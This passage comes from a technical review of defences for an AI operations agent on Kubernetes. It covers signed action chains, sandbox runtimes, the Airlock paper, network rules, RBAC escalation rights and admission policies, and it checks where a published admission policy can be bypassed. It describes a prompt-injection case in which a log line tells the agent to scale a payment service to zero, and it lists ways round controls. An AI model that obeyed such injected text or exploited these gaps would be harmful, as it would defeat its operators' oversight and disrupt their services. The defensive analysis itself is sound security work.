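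*CONTINUITY* therefore makes three checks at each stage. The signature must be valid, the key must belong to the component assigned to that stage, and the stage must be allowed to make the change. For the bank account, the third check needs a signed statement from a trusted directory that links the merchant's name to the account number. In the operations agent's system, the verifier would accept the adapter's key on the adapter's own results but not on a policy decision. If an attacker used the key to sign "the controller permits a restart of the database", the verifier would reject the message even though the signature was valid.

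The evaluation generated 2,560 attacks from 32 kinds of fault in four settings, including payments and software deployment. None caused a harmful effect with all the checks on. A system that combined a policy gateway with a permit for the exact final action, but didn't check what happened between them, let through 65.6% of the attacks. Removing the rule that ties each key to a stage let attacks through in four of the 128 combinations of fault and setting, and removing the check on where the chain began let them through in 16.

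The system's designers chose the faults themselves and ran no language model, so these figures show that each check works but don't measure how often real attacks would succeed. A check may still be important if removing it lets few faults through. Removing one of the limits on growing authority let none through, because other checks caught the same faults.

### Three agents on Kagenti

Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026) describes a two-week trial of Kagenti, a platform the company is developing for running agents. In January 2026 a Red Hat engineer deployed coordinator, worker and critic agents. The platform gave each agent pod a SPIFFE identity, renewed its certificates automatically, and registered it with an identity server for token exchange. The engineer didn't have to put identity keys in the agents' configuration.

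A proxy on each node handled the mutual TLS connections. When the engineer tested it, the proxy allowed calls from the agents' own namespace and the platform's namespace, and blocked a call from an unauthorised namespace before it reached an agent.

The rules in this test were based on namespace, however, rather than on each agent's own identity. Any of the three agents could therefore call the others, and a hijacked critic could have given orders to the worker. The node proxy also ignored a rule that limited which kinds of web request a caller could make, because enforcing it requires an additional proxy. An engineer who didn't test the rule might have assumed that it worked.

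Records of the agents' actions disappeared twice without an error message, once because the agents sent them to the wrong port and once because a filter discarded them. The agents also couldn't find one another, so the engineer typed in their addresses by hand. Red Hat says a later version added agent discovery and signed agent descriptions.

This trial was one engineer's test of an early release of the company's own software, and it included no attacks on the agents. Red Hat's comparison of SPIFFE with service-account tokens is also out of date, because it calls the tokens long-lived by default, which was true only of older versions of Kubernetes. The failures are more informative than the successes because they show that the rules and logs needed testing before they used each agent's identity correctly, even though assigning the identities took little work.

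### What NIST recommends and leaves open

In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents and asked for comments. It received more than 600, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since published two blog posts on the subject, and in September it finalised general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

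According to @IT, the August post *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) criticises shared user credentials, long-lived keys and excessive rights. The post points to standards that could help, including DPoP and Transaction Tokens. DPoP makes a stolen token harder to use by requiring whoever presents it to prove they have the key tied to that token. Transaction Tokens carry the details of an authorization along a chain of calls.

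The October post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved when the stakes rise. The rules for what an agent may do should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and the agent should leave a record it can't alter. To stop a confused deputy, NIST wants delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions used together, rather than relying on identity alone.

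These are design goals, and a company can't yet certify a product against them. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten goals. It plans demonstrations and a practical guide with worked examples, but the description of Galluzzo's November talk still called the demonstration project "planned".

In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked questions that were still unsettled at the start of the year, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, how to connect it to a person's identity when that person approves an action, and how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. For the operations agent, a fixed identity makes the log easier to follow, while a new identity for each incident makes it easier to withdraw access when the incident ends. A company can get some of both benefits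 by keeping one service account and issuing a separate short-lived token for each task.

The paper also left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. If the card processor's own agent asked the tool controller for details of a failed payment, the company's cluster couldn't confirm that agent's identity, so the controller would have to rely on the processor's claims about which agent was calling and what it was allowed to do.

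## Isolation between containers, pods, nodes and clusters

Giving each adapter its own identity achieves little if the agent can read the adapters' tokens. Whether the agent can read them depends largely on where the programs run, because an attacker who controls one program can reach others through whatever they share.

| Two programs in | What they share | What an attacker who controls one can reach |
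|---|---|---|
| Two containers in one pod | A network address, a service account, the node's kernel and any volume that both mount | The other container's open ports, the shared files, and every service that the pod's identity and network rules allow |
| Two pods on one node | The node's kernel and the node's own credentials | Only what the network rules allow, or every pod on the node if the kernel has a usable flaw |
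| Two nodes in one cluster | The control plane and the cluster's network | Whatever the API server allows the first node and its pods to do |
| Two clusters in one cloud account | The account's administrators, roles and often its network | The other cluster, if a stolen role or stored credential works there |
| Two cloud accounts | Usually the company's login system, Git server and deployment tools | The other account, if one of those shared systems gives access to it |

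An ordinary container is a group of processes that the kernel isolates from the node's other processes and files. Every container on the node makes its system calls to that same kernel, so a flaw in it can let code in one container take over the whole node. In a panel discussion published by Superuser, one speaker made the broader claim that anything shared is vulnerable.

A node holds the tokens and mounted secrets of every pod on it. It also has its own credential for the API server, which Kubernetes normally limits to requests about that node and its pods. An attacker who controls the node can probably switch off its network rules too. For example, the network plugin Cilium works through an agent on each node and programs in the node's kernel, according to its *Threat Model*.

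If the Kubernetes adapter runs on the same node as the agent's sandbox, code that escapes from the sandbox gets a token that can restart the payment service. Podala Narasimha puts agents, the gateway, the tool servers and the sandboxes in separate namespaces, but Kubernetes may still place pods from all four on one node. To prevent this, an engineer has to reserve some nodes for untrusted code and keep the adapters off them.

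Reserved nodes still run a few other pods, because clusters usually run networking, logging and monitoring programs on every node. An attacker who takes over a sandbox node also gets those programs' tokens. If the monitoring program can read every secret in the cluster, reserving nodes doesn't protect the payment database password, so the company should check these programs' permissions first.

A second cluster has its own control plane, and an administrator's token from one cluster normally doesn't work in the other. Podala Narasimha allows for an agent that runs in a management cluster and administers others. In that setup, the separation may protect only the management cluster, because an attacker there could get credentials for the payments cluster and all the others. For one operations agent in one cluster, reserved nodes are probably enough. A separate cluster or account is more useful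 for a credential broker that serves several clusters, and for the audit log, which the company will need most after an attacker has taken over the cluster.

### gVisor and Kata Containers

gVisor and Kata Containers both put another kernel between the container and the node. gVisor intercepts the container's system calls and handles them in its own kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and exposes much less of the node's kernel to the container. Kata Containers starts a small virtual machine for each pod, with a full guest kernel inside. The Kubernetes setting RuntimeClass selects the runtime for a pod.

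| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Kata Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What answers the container's system calls | The node's kernel | gVisor's own kernel | The virtual machine's kernel |
| What an attacker has to break to reach the node | The node's kernel | gVisor, and usually the node's kernel too | The guest kernel in most cases, then the software that runs the virtual machine |
| Main cost | None extra | Slower system calls | A slower start and more memory |

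Neither runtime is unbreakable. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) cites flaws in gVisor's network code and cases of agents escaping from containers and virtual machines.

A strong boundary doesn't protect whatever the operator shares across it. Docker treats the virtual machine as the main trust boundary of its agent sandboxes and gives the agent administrator rights inside. By default, its run command shares the developer's current directory with the agent, and Docker warns that the agent can change anything there, including build scripts and Git hooks. If the developer later runs one of those scripts outside the sandbox, any code the agent added to it runs with the developer's rights. Docker offers a safer mode in which the agent works on a private copy.

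Podala Narasimha notes that gVisor slows programs that make many system calls, but gives no measurements. Most of the recent figures from suppliers are for start-up time. Starting a new pod takes about a second, according to the Kubernetes blog. Google's managed version can supply one in less than a second, up to 90% faster than a cold start, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Agent Sandbox for secure AI agents on Kubernetes*. That gain comes from starting pods in advance, so it doesn't show how much gVisor slows a running script. The operations agent's scripts mostly read large log files, so the company should time a few real searches under each runtime before it chooses.

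### A sidecar that holds the credentials

Many designs run the credential proxy as a sidecar, a second container in the agent's pod that supports the main one. This is convenient because each agent gets its own proxy, which can treat every request as coming from that agent. If Kubernetes mounts the card processor's key only in the sidecar, the agent can't read it from its own files or environment variables.

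Kubernetes network policies apply to whole pods, so if the sidecar may connect to the card processor, the agent can too, bypassing the sidecar's checks. The agent would have no key, but it could still use anything at that address that doesn't require one. Some sidecars try to prevent this by filtering traffic inside the pod. They need administrative rights over the pod's network settings, and the filter fails if the agent gets the same rights.

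All containers in a pod share its service account, so the agent may also be able to present the sidecar's token to an outside broker and get the key directly.

Stronger runtimes such as gVisor and Kata Containers don't fix the third problem, because they isolate the pod as a unit. An attacker who breaks out of the agent's container into the virtual machine's kernel can read the sidecar's memory without escaping to the node.

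The proxy should therefore run in a separate pod, on a node that doesn't run untrusted code. This adds a short network trip to each request, and the proxy has to check the caller's workload identity. A sidecar is still reasonable for jobs that involve no extra authority, such as encrypting the agent's connections with the agent's own certificate.

### Airlock: enforcement in a second virtual machine

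*Airlock*, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, is designed to defend against an attacker who controls the agent's whole virtual machine, including its kernel. It uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host computer's operating system. Airlock runs the agent and the program that supervises it in separate confidential virtual machines. If they shared one, the computer's owner still couldn't interfere with either, but the agent could attack the supervisor.

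The agent's machine has only two ways to reach the outside world, a network socket and a file system, and the supervisor's machine serves both. When the agent opens a connection, the supervisor checks the destination and the type of request. If the policy allows it, the supervisor opens the real connection itself and replaces the agent's placeholder credential with the real one. Trusted firmware below both machines prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything else. The supervisor's machine accepts no incoming connections from the agent's machine, which reduces the attack surface.

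Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each with an agent called OpenClaw. They compared Airlock with the same software in a single confidential machine:

| Measure | One machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Part of that time spent on local work | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Rate of large transfers between agent and supervisor | | | −51% to −70% |
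| Rate of small writes that must reach the disk immediately | | | −35% |
| Rate of other file operations | | | −14% at most |

The whole task slowed down much less than the local work because the model's replies took more than 70% of the time. Local work took only 15.5 of the average task's 85.7 seconds, so a runtime that doubled that time would have lengthened the task by about 18%. Based on this rough estimate, gVisor and Kata Containers are probably fast enough for agents too, although a script that searches a huge log could be an exception.

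These figures are provisional. Processors with the necessary Arm technology weren't on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a development board that imitates it in software. The agent also had two processor cores under Airlock but shared three with the supervisor in the comparison. This difference may account for part of the slowdown. Differences of a few per cent mean little, since tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% sooner under Airlock, with the agent taking fewer steps.

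Airlock can also send its log to an append-only service outside the computer. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until that service has stored a record of it, so an attacker who later takes over the supervisor can't erase the evidence. The wait averaged 259 milliseconds per connection and raised the average task time by another 4%, to 95.0 seconds.

Like other fixed checks, Airlock doesn't prevent harmful use of a permitted service. It also can't run in an ordinary cluster today, because it needs modified firmware, and versions for Intel and AMD processors are future work. A company can get part of the benefit now by running the tool controller on a different node from the agent, so that an attacker who takes over the agent's node doesn't control the policy or the credentials. Unlike Airlock, this arrangement requires trusting the cloud provider's machines.

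### Where each component goes

For the operations agent, the company could divide the cluster into nodes for untrusted code and nodes for trusted components:

| Component | Where it runs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A new pod for each task, under gVisor or Kata Containers, on an untrusted node | Its code may attack the kernel |
| Agent loop | Its own pod on an untrusted node | The design already assumes that an attacker controls it |
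| Tool controller and policy engine | Their own pods on trusted nodes | They have to keep working if the agent's node falls |
| Adapters | One pod each on trusted nodes | A flaw in one shouldn't expose another's credential |
| Credential broker | Its own pod on a trusted node, or another cluster if it serves several | It holds the most valuable secrets |
| Audit log | Another cloud account | It has to survive the loss of the cluster |

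Code that escapes from the sandbox could steal the agent's token if the sandbox and the agent share a node. This matters little when the sandbox belongs to the same agent, because an attacker who controls the sandbox can probably influence the agent through the results it returns. The risk is greater if the website team's sandboxes use the same nodes, since a flaw in that team's agent would expose the operations agent's identity. Teams whose agents have very different rights should each have their own untrusted nodes.

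The sandbox should also be deleted after each task, as Podala Narasimha recommends. Otherwise, a file that one task leaves behind can affect the next. The component that creates new sandboxes needs the right to create pods, which is a powerful permission.

### What Agent Sandbox does and what it leaves to the operator

Agent Sandbox gives Kubernetes a standard way to run such environments. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced it in November as a project of SIG Apps, the Kubernetes group responsible for running applications. The project adds a new kind of object, the Sandbox, that describes one pod with a stable name and its own storage. A controller program watches for these objects and creates the pods. The controller can also pause a pod, resume it later with its files intact, or delete it at a set time.

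Optional extensions help manage larger numbers of sandboxes. An engineer writes a template, the controller keeps a pool of ready pods based on it, and a user or program claims a pod when needed.

The project has changed quickly. Its latest version was 0.4.3 when its maintainers wrote to the Kubernetes mailing lists on 1 May (Kuo, 2026, *Agent Sandbox updates*). By late November, the installation instructions in Kubernetes' *Overview* used version 1.0.2, although the Sandbox object still had a beta label. Older examples such as Podala Narasimha's, which uses the earlier alpha form, may need changes.

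Despite its name, a Sandbox object doesn't isolate anything by itself. The *Overview* says that the project leaves isolation to runtimes such as gVisor and Kata Containers, and its simplest example specifies only a name and a container image. In most clusters, that would create an ordinary container that shares the node's kernel. Kubernetes' *Runtime API* lists safer defaults for sandboxes that come from a template. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* provides an optional policy with which the API server rejects unsafe ones:

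| Setting | Sandbox created directly | Sandbox from a template | With the optional policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The cluster's default | The cluster's default, unless the template names another | Must be gVisor |
| Service-account token | Present, unless someone turns it off | Absent, unless the template asks for it | Must be absent |
| Incoming connections | No rule | Only from the project's own router | Not covered |
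| Outgoing connections | No rule | Public internet only, without private addresses or the cloud metadata service | Not covered, except that the pod can't use the node's own network |
| Node's files and extra system rights | Whatever the cluster allows | Whatever the cluster allows | Forbidden |

An engineer therefore has to choose a runtime, install the policy and write the network rules. The policy accepts only gVisor, so a company that uses Kata Containers has to edit it first. It also checks the containers that run briefly while a pod starts, where somebody could otherwise hide an unsafe setting.

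The template's default network rule is too loose for the operations agent, because a script that reads the payment log could send the log to any public address. The default also lets the script reach the API server if the server has a public address. Without a token, the script could do little on the server, but it could still try to exploit a flaw in it. Leaving the template's list of permitted destinations empty blocks all outgoing connections.

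When an engineer corrects a template, new network rules apply to existing sandboxes immediately, but a new runtime setting applies only to pods that the controller creates afterwards. After changing the runtime from the default to gVisor, the engineer should replace the old sandboxes, including unused ones in the pool, because the controller keeps those by default.

Platforms that build on Agent Sandbox choose their own defaults. kagent's *Agent Sandbox* describes defaults that block outgoing connections except to listed domains but let the agent read any file in its environment. These defaults protect the network well, but the agent can still read any secret mounted in the pod.

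### Network rules for each component

In a cluster without network policies, any pod can usually connect to any other pod and to the internet. The safest starting point is a policy that refuses every connection in both directions, to which engineers add only what each component needs:

| Component | Permitted outgoing connections |
|---|---|
| Operations agent | The tool controller, a proxy for the model provider, and the name server |
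| Tool controller | The adapters, the credential broker, the login system and the approval service |
| Kubernetes adapter | The API server |
| Git adapter | The Git server |
| Sandbox | None, or only the credential proxy if a script has to check the card processor |

Each permitted connection needs a rule at both ends. An attacker who takes over an untrusted node may be able to remove its rules for outbound traffic, but the Git adapter's node still enforces its own rule about who may connect. Kubernetes only stores these policies and relies on the cluster's network plugin to apply them. If the plugin doesn't support them, they have no effect and nothing reports an error, so somebody should test them by trying a forbidden connection from the agent's pod.

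The agent has no route to the API server, as in Podala Narasimha's design, so a stolen token is useless from inside the agent's pod. The network rules also have to block the cloud metadata service, because in many clusters an ordinary pod can get the node's cloud credentials from it.

Other systems differ on whether they block connections by default. Docker's sandboxes block outgoing connections unless a rule permits the destination. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, offers a strict level of network isolation in its testing platform, but it applies only if the platform's operator makes it the default. METR's *Sandbox network isolation* includes a useful limit on exceptions: a single test may tighten its group's rules but can't loosen them.

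### Destinations by name, and what stays open

Standard Kubernetes network policies refer to pods and IP addresses, but outside services change their addresses often. Plugins such as Cilium can permit a destination by name. The plugin passes the pod's name lookups through its own proxy, records the addresses returned for permitted names, and allows connections to those addresses. In a Kubernetes demonstration, two sandboxes with different service accounts tried to copy a repository from GitHub. Only the first had permission to reach GitHub, so the second failed until an engineer added a rule for it.

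Restricting connections by domain name is fairly coarse. Large hosting companies serve many sites from the same addresses, so allowing one site may also allow connections to others. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can restrict connections more narrowly.

DNS lookups can still carry data out unless the cluster restricts them to listed names. Docker restricts them by sending its sandboxes' lookups to an internal resolver that applies the network policy. A sandbox with no outgoing connections needs no DNS lookups.

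The model endpoint is harder to close, because the agent can't work without it and the provider receives everything the agent reads. A rule that permits the provider's name also can't distinguish the company's account from an attacker's account with the same provider. If the agent can connect only to a proxy that removes any credential the agent sends and adds the company's key, the data can go only to the company's account. What the provider then does with the data depends on the contract, so the log adapter should remove customers' card details before the data reaches the provider.

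### Amazon, Microsoft and Google's services

The three large cloud providers each sell a managed Kubernetes service: Amazon's EKS, Microsoft's AKS and Google's GKE. Podala Narasimha compares them from the providers' documentation as of late 2026:

| | Amazon EKS | Microsoft AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger runtime | None managed; the customer installs gVisor or Kata Containers | Managed Kata Containers, on nodes that run Azure Linux | Managed gVisor |
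| Agent Sandbox | The customer installs the open-source version | The customer installs the open-source version | A managed add-on with a pool of ready pods, which refuses sandbox connections by default |
| Outgoing connections by name | Not in Amazon's own network plugin; the customer adds Cilium or a proxy | A paid add-on, which needs Cilium-based networking | Included with one of Google's networking options |
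| Limits on the name rules | Those of the added software | Possible slowdown above about 1,000 requests per second per pod | At most 50 addresses per name |
| Private connection to the provider's models | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an optional perimeter that restricts where data can go |

Other sources support the first two rows. AWS Labs' *Agent Sandbox* example installs gVisor with a script that runs when a node starts, then adds the open-source controller. It leaves limits on outgoing connections to a separate example. The Kubernetes project's example for AKS uses Microsoft's Kata runtime and keeps a pool of pods ready because virtual machines are slow to start.

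The networking rows come only from Podala Narasimha's reading, and providers change these features often. The entry for Amazon may be wrong for EKS Auto Mode, in which Amazon also manages the nodes. A company should check the current documentation before it buys or installs anything for this purpose.

On the evidence so far, sandboxing the operations agent takes the least work on GKE and the most on EKS, where the customer has to keep patching the runtime after installing it. If nobody on the payment team has time for that, a managed runtime is safer, because an unpatched flaw in gVisor could let a script take over the whole node.

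## Restricting what an agent can do through the Kubernetes API

Runtimes and network rules can stop the agent from reaching the API server, but the Kubernetes adapter has to connect to it. If an attacker takes over the adapter, or a bug makes it send the wrong request, only the API server's checks limit what happens to the cluster.

### How the API server checks a request

The Kubernetes documentation gives the order in which the server handles a request to change something:

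1. Authentication establishes who is calling. For the adapter, the server verifies the service-account token, which gives it a user name made up of the account's namespace and name.
2. Authorization establishes whether that caller may perform this kind of action on this kind of object. Most clusters use role-based access control (RBAC), in which a role lists permissions and a role binding gives the role to an account.
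3. Admission checks the content of the request, such as how many copies of a service it asks for. It can change the request or reject it.
4. The server checks that the object is well formed and stores the change.

The server can also write an audit event that records the request.

RBAC permissions are additive, and RBAC has no deny rules. If one engineer gives the adapter a narrow role and another gives it a broad one, the adapter has the permissions of both. Admission control can still block a request that the roles allow, and a single rejection is enough to stop it.

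According to the Kubernetes documentation, admission controllers can't block requests to get, list or watch objects. If RBAC lets the adapter read secrets, no admission policy can stop it from reading the payment database password. Permission to read pods can also expose the password, because a pod's definition includes its environment variables. Anyone who can read the pod can read a password typed there directly, but if the definition refers to a stored secret instead, they see only the secret's name.

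### Rights that lead to wider access

An RBAC permission pairs a verb, such as "get" or "create", with a type of object. Some pairs give away much more than their names suggest. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns about these:

| Right | Kubernetes' warning | Possible result in the payments namespace |
|---|---|---|
| Create pods, or objects that manage pods | It also gives access to the namespace's secrets and storage, and to the API rights of any service account there | A new pod receives the database password |
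| Read secrets | "List" and "watch" reveal the contents, just as "get" does | An account that can only list secrets still gets the password |
| Create service-account tokens | The holder can issue tokens for existing accounts | The adapter acts as a more powerful account |
| Use a node's kubelet through the API server ("nodes/proxy") | The holder can run commands in every pod on the node, without admission checks or audit logging | Someone reads the password from a running pod and leaves no audit event |
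| Impersonate users | The holder gains the rights of the users it can impersonate | The adapter acts as a cluster administrator |
| Bind roles | The holder can create bindings to roles with rights it doesn't have | The adapter gives itself a role that can read secrets |
| Escalate roles | The holder can create roles with more rights than it has | The adapter writes such a role |

Creating pods is probably the easiest of these to underestimate, because it sounds like routine operations work. The warning also covers objects that manage pods, so an account that can edit the payment service's settings has much the same power. Kubernetes advises treating boundaries within a namespace as weak, so the company should keep powerful service accounts and unrelated secrets out of the payments namespace.

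The guide has no separate warning about "pods/exec", the right to run commands inside a pod through the API server. Podala Narasimha excludes it from agents' roles, along with secrets, token creation and RBAC objects, because each is a direct way to gain more privilege. A shell in a payment pod can read whatever the payment service can read, including its password. Admission control can reject an exec connection, but it can't reject an ordinary read.

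A "read-only" role that allows "get" on everything also lets its holder run commands, because "get" on "nodes/proxy", the kubelet right, is enough to do so. Wildcards make this mistake likely, and Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* warns that they also cover any object type added to the cluster later.

The bind and escalate permissions are dangerous because they switch off a built-in protection. Normally the API server won't let an account create a role with permissions the account lacks, or bind anyone to such a role. Even this protection doesn't stop an account from sharing permissions it already has. If the adapter could create role bindings, it could give the agent's account its permission to delete pods. The agent would then need only a network route to the API server to restart services without the tool controller, so the adapter should have no rights over roles or bindings.

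The built-in "edit" role is risky for an adapter, even though it can't change roles, because it can read the namespace's secrets and run pods under any service account there. Either permission can give the adapter another service account's access, which is why the "view" role leaves out secrets.

### A minimal role for the restart

Suppose the adapters' service accounts are in a namespace called "tools". To restart the payment service by deleting its pods, the Kubernetes adapter needs only this role:

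```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: payment-restarter
  namespace: payments
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "delete"]
```

The empty API group contains Kubernetes' basic objects, including pods. A role binding in the payments namespace gives the role to the adapter's account, even though the account belongs to another namespace. If the log adapter reads live logs through the API server, its role would allow "get" on pod logs instead of "delete" on pods. The agent loop and the sandbox need no role. Outside the system namespace, Kubernetes lets a new service account read only basic information about the API.

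The role omits "deletecollection", which deletes many objects with one request. The role is still too broad for the restart rule, because it lets the adapter delete any pod in the payments namespace, such as the one that runs the payment queue. RBAC can limit some permissions to objects with particular names, but the payment pods get new names every time they restart.

Podala Narasimha's adapter instead uses a rollout restart, which changes a timestamp in the service's Deployment, the object that specifies its software, settings and number of copies. Kubernetes then replaces the pods gradually, so customers can keep paying. RBAC can limit the adapter to changing one named Deployment, but it can't limit which fields the adapter changes, so the adapter could also replace the software or give the pods another secret. Permission to delete pods is weaker than permission to change the Deployment,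 and the adapter can avoid most of the interruption by deleting one pod at a time and waiting for its replacement.

### What RBAC cannot express

Both versions of the restart need limits that depend on the content of a request or of the object it changes. An admission policy can set some of them:

| Rule | RBAC | Admission policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scale the payment service, but never to zero | Can permit scaling, but can't limit the number | Can require at least one copy |
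| Delete only the payment service's pods | Only by name, and the names change | Can check each pod's label |
| Restart through the Deployment and change nothing else | Can permit changes to that Deployment, but not field by field | Can compare the old and new versions |
| Restart at most once in ten minutes | No | No, because it keeps no count of earlier requests |
| Read the log without any passwords in it | No | No, because admission doesn't check reads |

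The ten-minute limit therefore depends on the tool controller, and keeping passwords out of the agent's reach depends on the log adapter and the controller's filtering.

According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, an engineer lists the object types and operations a policy covers, then adds conditions that narrow it further, for example to certain callers. The rules are short expressions that must be true for the server to accept the request. They can refer to the new object, the existing one, and details of the request such as the caller's name.

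The policy has no effect until the engineer also creates a binding, as Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* shows. The binding determines whether a violation leads to a refusal, a warning or a note in the audit event. A binding set only to "Audit" records the request to scale to zero and lets it through.

For the payment service, a policy could cover the deletion of pods by any service account in the tools namespace. If the service's pods have the label "app: payment-service", one expression is enough:

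```text
oldObject.metadata.labels['app'] == 'payment-service'
```

Here "oldObject" is the pod as it was before the deletion. If a pod has no such label, the expression causes an error, and by default the server refuses the request. The adapter can't get around the policy by relabelling another pod, because its role doesn't allow it to update pods. If a bug made the adapter treat an empty service name as "every pod in the namespace", RBAC would allow all those deletions, but the policy would allow only those of the payment service's pods.

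A new policy can also block a restart that the company needs. Policies don't act on objects that already exist, so nobody may notice that an old Deployment breaks a newer rule. Learnk8s' *Validating Admission Policies with Kubernetes (GA in 1.30)*, a tutorial, points out that a rollout restart of such a Deployment fails. Deleting the pods could be worse, because if the new rule covers pod creation by any account, the server would accept the deletion and then refuse the replacements. It's safer to start a broad policy in audit mode and correct the objects it flags before enforcing it.

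### Podala Narasimha's architecture

Podala Narasimha combines RBAC and admission control with most of the separations described in earlier sections. His design has seven layers: identity, authorization and admission, isolation of generated code, network rules, the gateway, protection of data and secrets, and detection while the system runs. Approvals and spending limits apply across all seven.

Podala Narasimha also splits the agent into a reader and a planner. The reader uses read-only tools to examine logs and returns a structured summary, and the planner proposes actions without receiving the raw text. A sentence injected by a customer can therefore affect a restart only through the summary. An attacker who controls the reader can still make the summary false, and Podala Narasimha lists misleading summaries among the remaining risks.

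How much the agent may do alone depends on the environment. It can restart a service freely in development, but restarting one in staging triggers a notification, and restarting one in production requires approval. His sample gateway policy doesn't quite match this plan. It permits disruptive tools only with approval and only in namespaces whose names begin with "prod-", so it would refuse a restart in development. This error doesn't weaken security, but it would annoy developers and might tempt them to loosen the policy.

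In one of his examples, which involves no attacker, an agent keeps restarting a service that is failing because of a database it depends on, and each restart makes the incident worse. RBAC and admission control would allow every restart. He proposes a circuit breaker that stops the agent after several failed repairs of the same object and passes the incident to a person.

The detection layer monitors for signs that another layer has failed. For instance, it can kill a sandboxed process that tries to open a service-account token, since the sandbox shouldn't contain one. An engineer can also disable the agent with a rehearsed procedure that revokes its identity, ends its gateway sessions and cuts off its network access.

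### Testing his admission policy

Podala Narasimha's sample admission policy covers requests to create, change or delete Deployments and StatefulSets, a similar type of object for services that keep data. In outline:

- It applies if the caller's user name begins with "system:serviceaccount:agents:".
- It refuses changes in the "agents" namespace and in namespaces whose names begin with "kube-".
- It refuses all deletions.
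- It refuses to set the number of copies to zero.

The first condition leaves out the adapters, which make the agent's changes from another namespace, so the server skips the policy for their requests. The table compares the printed version with one that also covers the tools namespace, assuming that RBAC allows each request:

| Request | Printed policy | With the tools namespace added |
|---|---|---|
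| The agent's account scales the payment service to zero | Refuses | Refuses |
| The adapter's account does the same | Skipped, so the service stops | Refuses |
| The adapter does the same while impersonating an engineer | Skipped | Skipped |
| The agent's account changes the gateway's own Deployment | Allows | Allows |
| The adapter deletes pods | Not covered | Not covered |
| The adapter reads a secret | Not checked | Not checked |

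The printed policy stops the agent's own account, but that account should have no write permissions, so RBAC would already have refused the request. The policy therefore adds little against the agent, and it doesn't cover the accounts that hold the real authority. Elsewhere in the paper, Podala Narasimha says that the admission rules should match "agent and tool identities", so he evidently intended to cover both. But he says to match them in the bindings, which narrow a policy by object and namespace. The policy itself checks the caller's name, so the correction has to go there.

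The correction has to put the two namespaces into one match condition, joined by "or". If a policy has several match conditions, the server applies it only when all of them are true. Adding a separate condition for the tools namespace would make the policy apply to nobody, because no account is in both namespaces.

The gateway example needs a different fix. Podala Narasimha's sample network rule puts the gateway in a namespace called "agentgateway-system", which the admission policy doesn't protect. Listing permitted namespaces would be safer than listing forbidden ones, because it would also cover namespaces created later.

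The rule about zero copies may also have a gap, because it accepts any request that omits the number of copies. If some software treats zero as an empty value and leaves it out, the request would pass. The company should test the rule by trying to scale a service to zero, both by editing the Deployment and by using Kubernetes' separate scaling request.

Anyone who can edit the policy or its binding can turn these checks off. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* (2026) describes a way to load policies from files on the API server so that they are always active, but the feature is in alpha and disabled by default.

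### The restart from proposal to audit event

With the minimal role and the policy on pod labels in place, a restart passes through the whole deployment like this:

| Step | What happens | What still holds if this step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | It reads the log and proposes to restart the payment service | The tool controller refuses any call outside the written policy |
| Tool controller | It identifies the agent, checks the policy and the ten-minute limit, and holds the call | The adapter still requires the engineer's signed approval. Nothing later enforces the ten-minute limit. |
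| Approval | The engineer approves the exact call on a phone | RBAC and admission still confine the change to payment pods, but a needless restart goes ahead |
| Adapter | It checks the approval and asks the API server to delete the pods one at a time | RBAC and admission apply as before. Nothing later checks the approval. |
| Authentication | The API server verifies the adapter's token | A thief with the token can do only what RBAC and admission allow the adapter |
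| RBAC | The server confirms that this account may delete pods in the payments namespace | Admission still refuses the changes that its rules cover. Nothing later checks reads. |
| Admission | The server confirms that each pod belongs to the payment service | RBAC has already limited the request to pods in one namespace. Nothing later can stop it. |
| Audit event | The server records the request | The ledger still has the approval and the adapter's result |

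Every later check still applies if the agent is compromised, but compromising the adapter removes the approval and the ten-minute limit. An attacker could then cause a serious outage by restarting the payment service repeatedly until somebody revokes the adapter's account. The attacker couldn't use that account to scale the service to zero, change its software or open a shell in its pods.

The company could make the API server check approvals too, through an admission webhook, an outside program that the server calls before accepting a change and that would look up the approval in the ledger. This protects against a compromised adapter, but it adds a program to the trusted computing base, and the company has to decide what happens when the webhook is down. If the server rejects restarts whenever it can't reach the webhook, a webhook fault could prolong an outage of the payment service. For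 a service that a restart can't seriously harm, the simpler arrangement without the webhook is probably better.

The table and Podala Narasimha's evaluation are both based on how the checks should work. He reports no measured rates of successful attacks and no figures for delay or cost, and he describes no attempt by testers to break the design. His chart gives every threat at least two layers of protection, but the entries are his judgments. In one example, an injected log line tells the agent to scale a service to zero. He counts the admission policy as protection if the gateway's policy is wrong, but the admission policy as printed would not provide that protection.

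He proposes several experiments for later work. One would put injected text into a test cluster's logs, tickets and tool descriptions, then measure how often attacks succeed with different layers switched on. Another would disable all the layers above a given check and see whether that check can stop the harmful request on its own. This second experiment would have exposed the mismatch between the namespaces, and it's easy to run. An engineer can give a test adapter permission to scale a service, use the adapter's token to ask the API server for zero copies, and see whether the service stays up.

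## Protecting configuration and administrative paths

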